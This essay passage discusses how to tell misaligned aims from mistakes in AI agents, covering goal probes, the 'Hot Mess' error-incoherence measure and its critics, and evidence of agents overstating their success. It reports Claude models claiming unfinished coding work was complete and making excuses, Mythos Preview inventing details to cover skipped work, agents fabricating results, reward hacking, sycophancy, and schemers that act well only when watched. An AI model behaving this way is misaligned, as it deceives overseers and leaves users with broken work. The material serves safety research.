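Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar proposal for people, which treats human biases as sensible solutions to problems in the environment where humans evolved. They object that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Christiano similarly warned against inferring a system's aim from its rewards. Training records are therefore more useful for listing likely aims and errors than for choosing between them.

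### Looking inside the system

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to illustrate what inspection can add. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, matching his bet, instead of folding. She may want money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

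Her thinking would differ, though. If Alice were a program, one version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. Anyone who read the program could tell the two apart, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really stood for that. A neural network's variables have no labels, so researchers have to work out what its internal activity represents.

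Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. The model had to reach a goal square by moving one step at a time through grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. Its prompt described the whole grid. The researchers trained probes on the model's internal activity to reconstruct where it represented the walls, the goal and its own position. The maps were blurred, but on average they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

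They then found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map decoded from the model's activity. The share ranged from 88.4% in fairly open grids to 37.4% in mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate internal maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial part of the failures. Similarly, finding that the clean-up agent internally represented the 300 customers as test accounts would favour row 2.

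The percentage probably overstates somewhat how many wrong moves came from a wrong map. There are only four directions, and often two of them lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves will match a wrong map by luck. It is also unclear whether the model used the information that the probes found. Its choices didn't change when the researchers altered the activity in a single layer at the positions they had probed. They changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The calculation also assumes that the model's aim is to reach the goal square.

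In another test, the researchers put a key in some grids that had no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. This could reflect a goal of getting the key or a mistaken belief that the key was needed. The researchers suspect an association from training, since keys usually help players progress in games, but that association could have produced either the goal or the mistaken belief.

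Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that inspecting a system's internals can reveal its goals at all. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could identify the task from a network's raw weights. It did no better than chance. They argue that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that the implementations share no pattern. That is a reasonable warning against expecting a probe made for one system to work on another. But they concede that the classifier may have been unsuited to the job. Goals are also harder to detect in raw weights than in a network's activity as it runs.

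Inspecting a system's internals is the most promising of these replies because it adds evidence that behaviour doesn't contain. However, it still requires assuming what the internal signals mean. Arghal and colleagues tried to alter those signals, and their results show that tests of this assumption don't yet work reliably, even in a small grid.

### Goals as good predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a different solution, the intentional stance. On this view, people are justified in ascribing a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict what it will do, and there is no further fact about the goal that the evidence could fail to reveal.

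MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a formula. They take a possible goal, work out how an agent with that goal would behave at various levels of competence, and keep the level that best predicts the real system. The score is how much better this prediction does than assuming random behaviour. In their example, a mouse can go left or right and heads towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its score for the goal of getting cheese is

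0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because the formula allows competence below zero, which describes an agent that reliably chooses what it likes least. This again pairs opposite rewards with opposite planners. MacDermott and colleagues mention an easy fix, which is to make the score negative for any system that does worse than random. The fix is sensible, but it assumes that systems tend to get what they want.

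The formula also allows for only one kind of imperfection, the random errors of noisy rationality. If the clean-up agent misreads the same dates every time, the best-scoring goal will include deleting those customers, and the measure will classify a mistake as a goal. A richer version could allow for false beliefs, but someone would then have to decide which false beliefs were plausible. Inferring an agent's beliefs instead of its goals also requires assumptions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a method for recovering an agent's approximate model of its environment from its behaviour alone, but only for an agent that is known to be good at reaching the goals it is given.

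Prediction is also harder outside the situations already observed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour, even assuming that a world model guides the agent. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might keep predicting behaviour well when circumstances change and a spurious one might not, but they leave this to future work.

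Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores describe how well a system fits the framework someone has chosen for it, and aren't an objective property of the system. They accept that the scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. An incident report can meet that condition by listing the errors it treats as normal and the evidence for them, so that a reader who disagrees with the verdict can see where.

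Dennett's answer is enough for some decisions. If the company only wants to know whether this agent will delete customers again tomorrow, two explanations that make the same prediction are equally good. But they predict different results if the company changes the agent. As the last column of the table shows, improving the planner would prevent the deletions if row 2 is true, but not if row 1 is.

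## Comparing repeated runs to separate consistent from random errors

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation, but an agent built on a language model may delete the customer records in one run and keep them in the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) proposed using this variation to identify the kind of failure. An AI with a wrong aim should keep producing the same unwanted result because it is working towards it, while an AI that fails by accident should fail differently from one run to the next.

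They did the research in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They call a system a "hot mess" if its failures serve no goal. An example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant, but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians make the same distinction about measurements. A bathroom scale has a bias if it always shows two kilos too much, and variance if it shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it. Subtracting two kilos corrects the bias, but no single correction removes the variance.

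To apply this to an agent, give each run a score x, where 0 is the result the company wanted, and let m be the average score over all the runs. The error, which is the average of x², splits exactly into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is m, the distance between the average result and the wanted one. The variance is the average of (x − m)², which measures how far the runs differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

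error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if every run goes wrong in the same way, and 1 if the errors cancel out when the runs are averaged.

Suppose the company reruns the clean-up 20 times on copies of its database, and the agent deletes live accounts in 8 of the runs. If a failure scores 1 and a success scores 0, the average score is 0.40. The mean squared error is also 0.40, because 1 and 0 stay the same when squared. The reports on those 8 runs all omit the deletions, so the company can score the reports in the same way.

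| What the company scores | Failures | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting live accounts | 8 of 20 runs | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| Leaving the deletion out of the report | 8 of 8 reports | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On this test, the deletions look more like accidents, and the reports look more like the result of a wrong aim. The samples are small, though. Eight failures in 20 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 19% to 64%, so the error-incoherence of the deletions could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.81. Eight omissions out of 8 are compatible with a true omission rate as low as 63%.

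A more serious weakness of yes-or-no scores is that they make error-incoherence depend only on the failure rate. If the agent fails in a share p of its runs, the error is p and the bias squared is p², so the error-incoherence is always 1 − p. An agent will therefore look like a hot mess if it seldom fails and misaligned if it always fails, whatever the cause of its failures.

The measure becomes more useful when the company scores each customer's account separately and averages the results. Suppose two agents each delete 30 of the 300 customers per run. One deletes the same 30 every time, so its error is 0.10, all of it bias, and its error-incoherence is 0. The other deletes a new random 30 each time, so each customer has a 10% chance of being deleted. Its error is also 0.10, but its bias squared is only 0.01 and its error-incoherence is 0.9. Counting lost customers would not distinguish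 the two agents. Hägele and colleagues scored programming tasks in this way, treating each automatic test separately.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents.

The tests included two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (a wide range of subjects), and 500 software repairs from SWE-bench. The researchers also used a questionnaire on topics such as whether the model would accept being disconnected, and counted departures from the safe answer as errors. They collected at least 30 answers or attempts for each item. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they showed the model ten sets of worked examples and took three answers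 with each, so the variance includes the effect of irrelevant context as well as chance.

When the researchers repeated one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost every time. They picked this question because its answers were among the most variable, but it shows that a single answer may be weak evidence of what a model tends to do.

Their most robust finding is that, on every task and with every model, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. A higher failure rate alone would not explain it, at least on the programming tests, because failing every test more often lowers error-incoherence when each test is scored pass or fail.

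The researchers held difficulty constant by splitting the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half. On the science questions, the two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer answers had much higher error-incoherence. The result was similar for the software repairs.

This comparison controls for question difficulty, but another explanation remains. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make almost any of them look plausible. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. The experiment therefore shows that longer reasoning is correlated with more varied errors, but not that one causes the other.

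The correlation alone is of some use to an investigator. If errors on long jobs usually vary between runs, an agent that makes the same error at the end of a long job every time is unusual, and the company should look for a specific cause.

Unlike rambling, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Combining several answers reduced it more. The researchers took 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

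The company could use this without knowing anything about the agent's aims. It could have five copies of the agent each list accounts to delete, and delete only those on all five lists. If each copy wrongly lists customers in 40% of runs, and the copies err independently, all five will do so in about 1% of jobs. An agent that misreads the same dates every time would put the same customers on all five lists, so the procedure would not protect them.

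### Larger models

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds on the general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on the easier questions, but less consistent on the hardest ones. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, though inconsistency rose only slightly with model size on the hardest questions. Meta's Llama 3 models did not show that rise.

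In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that larger networks learn which point to aim for sooner than they learn to move towards it consistently. The largest network had about five million weights, far fewer than most language models have.

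They also counted a 2023 survey as evidence. Some participants ranked animals, people, AI models and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked the same list by how coherently each behaved. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

*The Hot Mess of AI* reports in its ICLR conference abstract that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM called this technically true but selective, since the overall results were mixed at best. One of the researchers replied that two of the three kinds of evidence, the survey and the bowl experiment, clearly showed more incoherence in larger models. But the survey recorded people's opinions about whether behaviour fits a single set of goals, not how much errors vary between runs. Without the survey, the evidence consists of one clear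 result from very small networks and an inconsistent one from language models. That is enough to doubt that size alone will make errors consistent, but not to predict how systems that are far more capable will fail.

### Consistent errors without a wrong aim

RobertM also objected that a system can make consistent errors because it lacks an ability. In the bowl experiment, the smaller networks eventually could not follow the right path and stopped, which reduced their variance but did not suggest that stopping there was their goal.

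The researcher who replied did not see the contrast RobertM was drawing between ability and propensity. He wrote that a propensity is only a tendency to behave in some way, which a lack of ability can produce, and suggested that RobertM might have meant "intention". This is a fair point about the word, but the objection holds with either word. The agent that misreads European dates will have an error-incoherence close to 0, but its error is still a mistake under the intent definition. Language models also repeat some false answers however often someone asks, and an agent with a false belief about what its operator wants may act on it every time.

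The company should therefore test the agent's ability before it draws conclusions from a consistent error. An agent that passes the test may still be acting on a false belief.

The choice of tasks also limits the results. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and one between what its training rewarded and what people intended. They think the second gap was small in their tasks, where the right answers were well defined. Reward hacking comes from that second gap, so it had little chance to appear in their experiments. They acknowledge that it could dominate the error where training rewards the wrong thing, and therefore recommend more research on it.

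So the company can infer little about its agent's reports from the finding that errors on science questions vary. An answer key for a good report is hard to write, and training may have rewarded reports that merely sounded successful.

### Varied errors with a wrong aim

A system can also pursue one goal by different means. In the Hugging Face attack, agents did many different jobs, but nearly all of those in METR's sample were trying to get to the scorer. Comparing only their commands would have shown a lot of variation.

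One commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that randomness is sometimes the best strategy. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. If someone counted every move except rock as an error, the player would look incoherent, however well the strategy worked.

Another commenter, David Johnston, defended the reasoning behind the test. He argued that a capable system with a wrong objective usually knows the best way to achieve it, so it has no reason to act differently unless the alternative is at least as good. A system that picked a new objective at random each day would not be very capable, because it would keep undoing its own work. He saw low bias and high variance as evidence, of uncertain strength, against the worry that AI systems will become skilful faster than they acquire the right aims.

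Johnston's argument works best when the investigator scores the result that the system might be aiming for. Suppose the clean-up agent aims to make its work look complete. In one run it leaves the deleted customers out of its report, in another it invents a successful check, and in a third it describes the customers as duplicates. These reports differ in wording and method, but all hide the loss. To score them as the same error, the company must already suspect what the agent is aiming for, so it needs the same list of possible goals that it would use to build a test with diverging situations.

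Variation that looks random may also follow a rule that nobody has noticed. RobertM complained that the research had assumed away schemers, AI systems that behave well while someone is measuring them and pursue other goals later. The researcher answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. That is right if the measurements include the occasions when it does so. If the company watches every rerun, a schemer may never fail. If half the runs contain a sign that someone is watching, and the agent deletes customers only in the other half, its failures will look random although it follows a fixed rule.

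To look for such a rule, the company should check whether the failures coincide with anything that changed between runs, such as the order of the accounts, a time limit or a mention of monitoring. It can then vary that feature on purpose. It should also keep the agent's random sampling at the original setting. With the randomness turned off, the agent will do nearly the same thing every time, so even a chance error will look consistent.

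### The size of the error

Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it does not measure how often a system fails or how much damage it does. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but the total is so small that the model could be extremely effective, and he saw no reason to be reassured about its goals. At the other extreme, a broken program that gives the same answer to every question has no variance.

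The researcher agreed about the broken program. He still thought that RobertM's imagined model would be much safer than one with consistent errors, because if it did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal would change over time and differ between copies. This would matter if many copies could otherwise work together against their operators. Such inconsistency is less reassuring to a company with one agent and one database. The company would be much better off with an agent that always leaves one old test account undeleted, which has an error-incoherence of 0 for that account, than with one that wipes the whole database in one run out of 100, which has an error-incoherence of 0.99.

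### The change of name

The researchers originally called their measure "incoherence", and much of the criticism was about that word. In ordinary speech, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or undermines its own plans. The measure compares separate runs, so an agent that carried out a careful but different plan in each run could still score high for incoherence.

One author agreed in the comments that the word had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. He noted that people might also use "coherence" to mean making few errors, or making errors that are related to one another within a single run. He conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially in superintelligent systems. The researchers revised the paper and the accompanying blog post, which now use the term "error-incoherence".

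Errors related within a run matter a good deal in the case of the deleted accounts. The agent deletes customers in only some runs, but whenever it does, its report leaves them out. An investigator who calculated one figure for the whole job could miss this consistent link between the deletion and the omission.

### What reruns can rule out

The 12 runs in which the agent spared the customers are the most informative part of the company's experiment. They show that the agent can do the job under the original instruction, so a complete lack of skill doesn't explain the other runs. They are also evidence against a fixed aim of getting rid of those customers, since an agent with that aim and the skill to act on it would probably have removed them in these runs too.

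Several explanations for the other 8 runs remain, including misalignment. The forum post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a high share of variance can have different causes. An agent may read something important early and lose track of it during a long job. It may never look for information it could easily have found. Or it may take everything into account and go ahead anyway, which would usually be misalignment. An agent that prefers finishing quickly to protecting customers might act on that preference in only some of its runs.

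The post suggests reruns to separate these causes. The company could repeat the relevant facts just before the agent deletes anything, for example that certain accounts have recent payments. If the failures stop, the agent had probably lost track of those facts, although, as with the reminder about login dates, the improvement would not settle whether it had forgotten them or disregarded them. In other runs, the company could give the agent an explicit way to request more information before it acts. If it asks and then spares the customers, it had probably not thought to look. Failures that persist after both changes are the most likely to come from a wrong aim. The post predicts that most of the varied errors on long jobs come from losing track, but it offers no experiment to confirm this.

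The company needs to rerun the reports under different conditions, because the agent could have omitted the deletions from 8 out of 8 reports because it had a wrong aim, didn't know about them, or was using a template with no space for problems. The company can show the agent a list of the customers it has just deleted and ask for a report with a section on anything that went wrong. If the agent still leaves them out, neither ignorance nor the template explains the omission. Measuring consistency doesn't show whether the agent's reporting errors always make its work look better.

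Even a large set of reruns can't establish what happened in the original run, because it only shows what the agent tends to do. If the agent lost track of the payments in 5 of the 8 failed runs and knowingly ignored them in the other 3, either failure could have caused the original deletion, and only the records of that run can show which one did.

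## Errors that favour the system

All eight reports that left out the deleted customers made the agent's work look better than it was. Measuring how much errors vary from run to run can't detect this bias, because an agent that always understates its failures gets the same score as one that always overstates them.

Suppose a taxpayer makes eight errors on a return. Carelessness is a good explanation if five lower the bill and three raise it, but a much poorer one if all eight lower it, even though the tax office might have excused any single error. The taxpayer could make all eight without deciding to cheat, by rechecking every figure that makes the bill look high and accepting every figure that makes it look low. An agent's errors can similarly tend to bring it approval, a higher grade or less work.

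### One user's experience with Claude

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes such a pattern in two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, the models often left parts undone and then reported that they had finished. They listed what they had done, sometimes with check marks, and said little about the rest. They tended to skip the trickier parts, where missing work was also harder to notice.

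When a second AI reviewed the work and found a gap, the models often made excuses, such as calling the missing part future work or claiming to be short of time when nobody had set a limit. Greenblatt tried letting a model stop only after it wrote a sentence promising that it had completed the job and gone through a checklist, but sometimes the promise was false. Yet when he asked directly whether a model had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not.

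In his longest example, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program from mostly ordinary Python to asynchronous ("async") code, which can do other work while it waits for a slow step. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a plan that listed the changes, called for tests and made the goal clear.

It then wrote async versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. It added none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they checked had not changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. Greenblatt checked quickly and found that things didn't work. When he asked how the program worked, the model did not mention what was missing. When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it said no. He then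 told it explicitly to remove the old versions and make everything async. It did part of this and again did not mention the rest. He had to prompt it several times to check whether it had finished.

Greenblatt sees a mixture of alignment and capability problems here. The existing tests relied on the old functions, and training may have penalised the model for changing tests, a common way to cheat. That would partly explain why the model didn't finish the conversion, but not why it didn't mention the unfinished parts.

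This is one user's experience, and his use of the models is unusual. He often runs them unsupervised for long periods on very difficult work that is hard to check. He expects these problems to be less common in ordinary programming with a person watching. He also didn't count errors that made the work look worse.

### Evidence from other agents' reports

A larger study suggests that misleading reports are common in ordinary programming too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). Of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 235 (69%) overstated success. In one case, the agent ran 225 tests successfully and reported "Done",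 but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place.

The 69% figure probably overstates the lean, because the sample contains only claims that somebody challenged, and users have little reason to challenge a report for being too modest. The disputed claims came from the collection in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, where Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that they could see only the problems that developers had corrected.

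Other researchers have set agents tasks designed to tempt them into misleading reports. *AgentDecept* (2026) includes a case much like the deleted accounts, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its quota of queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), some agents that couldn't complete a step made up a report and analysed it as if it were real. The researchers saw this in several families of models and suspected that the cause was a general incentive to finish the task. They chose the cases as illustrations, not to show how often agents do this.

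Errors that favour the system are harder to interpret when the system is under pressure. *DecepEval* (2026) describes agents that recognised the true state of their work and still overstated how complete it was. But in one case the instructions urged the agent to report success, so it may have been doing what it thought the user wanted.

### How grading can reward appearances

A grader can only reward what it can check, so training can favour work that merely looks good when that work takes less effort or is less likely to fail visibly. An editor's note on the forum LessWrong, where Greenblatt also published his essay, calls this the classic argument for expecting the behaviour he saw.

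Suppose an agent in training reaches a difficult part of a job. If it tries, it succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise fails, and the grader notices every failure. If it skips the part without mentioning it, the grader notices 10% of the time. Work that passes earns one point and work that doesn't earns none, so trying earns 0.7 points on average and skipping earns 0.9. Training will therefore make skipping more likely, although nobody wanted that. If an automatic check caught 95% of skipped parts, skipping would earn only 0.05 points on average.

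Greenblatt tentatively guesses that something like this happened to the Opus models, which would explain why they did worse on work that software can't easily check. Training may also have penalised long answers or cut off attempts that reached a length limit, which would further encourage a model to finish early. But he is inferring all this from the models' behaviour, and they may have done worse on work that is hard to check because such work is often also hard to do.

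### Trying without a plan

Greenblatt calls the general tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the system tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He doubts that a single coherent goal lies behind it. He thinks most of it comes from a patchwork of learned rules of thumb that scored well in training. One such rule might be to stop once the result looks complete. He thinks motivated reasoning, or arguing towards a conclusion one already favours, also contributes.

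One commenter thought this was too generous, because a model doing its best to get whatever training rewarded would behave the same way. The models' quick admissions are some evidence against a deliberate plan, since an agent that had plotted to hide skipped work would have little reason to admit it when first asked directly. But they don't rule one out, because training may have rewarded honest answers to direct questions without rewarding models for volunteering information.

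A system's reasoning can be biased towards a result without stating a preference for it. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) distinguishes two properties of a model's written reasoning. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, and motivated if that process was itself biased towards a particular conclusion. It can be both, as when an agent sincerely concludes that a job is finished because it looked hard for signs of success and barely looked for signs of failure.

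Howe and Carroll produced motivated reasoning in a small model, Llama 3 8B, by training it. In one pair of experiments, the model had to recommend either a safe option or a gamble. They rewarded one copy for choosing the safe option and another for choosing the gamble, then gave each copy written principles that called for the opposite choice. During training, both copies followed the principles less often and increasingly twisted them to justify the rewarded choice. The same thing happened in three other experiments, including one that rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests.

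A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. When one of the researchers rated 50 examples, the model's scores matched the researcher's exactly on 27 and were within a point on 46.

Since opposite rewards produced opposite arguments, the bias very probably came from the training rather than from a general habit of the model. But Llama 3 8B is far weaker than current agents, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. Their main prompt asked the model to give its view before working through the principles, which invites it to justify that view afterwards. Without that step, motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less smoothly.

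Researchers are also looking for motivated reasoning in models' internal activity. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses probes on this activity before and after a model writes its chain of thought.

The intent definition fits this behaviour awkwardly. If the clean-up agent sincerely believed that all was well, its report was honest, but the belief may have come from a tendency that had little to do with what the company wanted. Correction is again a useful test. The company can tell the agent plainly that it wants to hear bad news first, and give it time to look for some. If the bias persists when the agent has the facts and understands the request, misalignment is the better description, even if the agent's reasoning contains no intention to mislead. Greenblatt's models often circumvented strongly worded instructions to be thorough, so ignorance of his wishes is a poor explanation.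 They may still have lost track of those instructions, since the trouble usually began after they had done a lot of work.

### Bias towards its own work and towards the user

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models rate their own work too highly. Each model wrote a change to a program and then rated how likely it was to be correct. For comparison, the same change appeared in a new conversation as if the user had supplied it. In the new conversation, a working change got a higher rating than a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own change in its next response, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. When models rated their own work, ratings rose mainly for changes that didn't work.

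The effect was sometimes extreme when models rated the risk of an action. In some cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared to be the model's own action. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. This is good evidence that the errors favour the model, because only the action's apparent author changed.

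Khullar and colleagues found the effect in all ten models they tested, though not in every setting. They think it very unlikely that these models were scheming. Simply telling a model that it had written the change made little difference. The tests were short and simple, so the effect may be larger or smaller in long jobs. The easiest precaution for the company is to have a fresh copy of the model check the work from the logs. That copy should not see the agent's own report, because Greenblatt found that confident write-ups often misled reviewers.

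Errors can also favour a system by pleasing its user. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, is the best-known example. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, a model replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one after the user disagreed. The second figure is better evidence of harm, because the first can include cases where the user was right to disagree.

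Sycophancy extends beyond facts to personal advice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. Users tend to rate sycophantic answers as higher in quality, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A developer that trains on such ratings will therefore reward sycophancy.

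Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the word "sycophancy" assumes a motive. In ordinary speech, a sycophant flatters insincerely to gain something. Experiments on models usually measure agreement, which could also come from undue trust in the user. Under the intent definition, a model that agrees because it wrongly believes its user knows better has made a mistake.

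### Counting errors in both directions

To test for a lean, the company can list every false statement and important omission in the agent's reports, and mark whether each one favours the agent or counts against it. An error favours the agent if it makes the work look better or saves it effort. If the direction were a matter of chance, the probability that all of n independent errors would favour the agent is

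(1/2)^n

For the eight faulty reports, this is 1/256, or about 0.4%. If only seven of the eight had favoured the agent, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be 9/256, or 3.5%. With six it would be 37/256, or 14%, which is weak evidence. The company should decide what counts as favourable before reading the reports, and preferably ask someone who doesn't know what it suspects to mark them.

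A probability of 1 in 256 makes chance a poor explanation but does not show what the real cause is. The eight reports may also share a single cause, such as a badly designed template, which would make them closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

A more serious problem is that the agent had lost customers in all eight of these runs, so a mistake in reporting the loss would nearly always make things look better than they were. The company should therefore also read the reports on the 12 runs in which the agent lost no customers. A careless agent would sometimes report damage that never happened, or forget work it had done. If the agent's reports are wrong only when there is bad news, carelessness is a much less plausible explanation.

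The company could also set up jobs that can mislead the agent in either direction. In half of them, a tool prints a warning although everything has worked. In the other half, it prints a reassuring message although some deletions have failed. An agent that trusts its tools too much will be wrong about equally often in both halves. An agent biased towards concluding that it succeeded will investigate the warnings but accept the reassuring messages, like the taxpayer who rechecks only the high figures.

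### Innocent explanations for a one-sided record

Even an honest agent may overstate its success more often than it understates it. If it wrongly believes that something is broken, it looks again and will often discover its error, but if it wrongly believes that everything works, it stops and reports success. Its final reports will then lean towards success even if its misjudgements along the way were evenly split between these two kinds. This could explain many of the overstated claims that Yang and colleagues found.

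This explanation fails when the agent has already seen the problem. Greenblatt asked an AI to set up new computers with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the AI told him the task was done. When he later found the computers weren't set up properly and asked about it, the AI knew the script had failed.

The agent may instead have learned its optimism from human text. People fill progress reports with achievements, and a language model could copy that tone without trying to look good. If so, it should be just as positive about other agents' work. The company can test this by asking it to report on logs that clearly belong to another system.

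A comment on Greenblatt's essay gives some evidence against this explanation. The commenter runs a company that uses AI to look for security flaws in software, and found that when the AI can't find a real flaw, it reports things that aren't problems. These errors make the AI look successful, because its job is to find flaws, whereas copied optimism should have made it too ready to approve the software. But the AI might also be taking the request to look for flaws as a hint that there are some, a misunderstanding that Greenblatt has noticed too.

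Some agents may habitually report only completed steps. This would explain the omissions in the async job fairly well, because most of what the model left out was work it had not done. It is a poor explanation for the deleted accounts case, because deleting the 300 customers was a completed step.

Finally, the agent may be telling the company what the company seems to want to hear. The company can test this by saying in some runs that it suspects something went wrong. A sycophantic agent will tend to agree, even when nothing did, whereas an agent that tries to make its work look successful is more likely to defend it.

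### Alignment or capability

A researcher at an AI company, whom other commenters call Sam, accepted much of Greenblatt's account but thought it left out the good news. He listed kinds of conduct that had once seemed plausible for AI systems this capable, but that he believes current models don't show:

- working out how their training operates and acting to get a high reward from it;
- pursuing harmful goals persistently across many situations;
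- scheming to undermine their training, audits or other oversight;
- covering up mistakes strategically and refusing to admit them when asked;
- trying to influence the world beyond their task, for example by steering money to causes they like.

He finds the failures Greenblatt describes less frightening because they come from learned heuristics, which makes them easier to detect. He also concedes that he probably underestimated their importance before he read a draft of the essay.

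Greenblatt agreed about harmful goals, scheming and outside influence. He was less sure that no model tries to game its training, because some OpenAI models had thought fairly consistently about how a grader would judge them. He mostly agreed about cover-ups. He had not seen Opus 4.5 or 4.6 attempt a serious one, but an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had attempted one.

Another commenter thought that many of these failures involve both alignment and capability. Greenblatt says much the same about several of his examples. When an AI quietly relaxes a difficult requirement, it may not have understood the requirement, but it may also have failed to check because training didn't penalise this. As with the deleted accounts, the work and the report need to be judged separately. The difficulty of the async conversion may explain why Opus 4.5 did so little of it, but not why the model described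 the result as a deliberate approach.

### Later models

Greenblatt had not used Mythos Preview when he wrote the essay, but he guessed from Anthropic's published material that it was somewhat better behaved, though not hugely. He noted that it still reward hacked on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, a similar rate to earlier models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 a few days after the essay appeared. Commenters reported that the company claimed improvements on many of these behaviours, and one who had tried the model confirmed that it was better at finishing whole tasks.

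The system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, also contains examples of misconduct by Mythos Preview. In one example, as summarised by a commenter, Mythos Preview had never started part of a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking would delay the work. Anthropic took the examples from several versions of the model, so the released version may not behave this way. Still, a company that relies on asking its agent directly can't assume that a later model will tell the truth, even though Opus 4.5 and 4.6 usually did when Greenblatt asked them.

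## Moral and philosophical errors by a well-meaning system

An agent can pass every test for a hidden aim and still do great harm because it is wrong about what is good for people. Such an agent may report its failures as readily as its successes, stop when told to, and sincerely try to serve its operator. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano says that an aligned AI can make moral and psychological errors. He separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right. An aligned AI would also try to work out what is right, but it might fail, as a person might.

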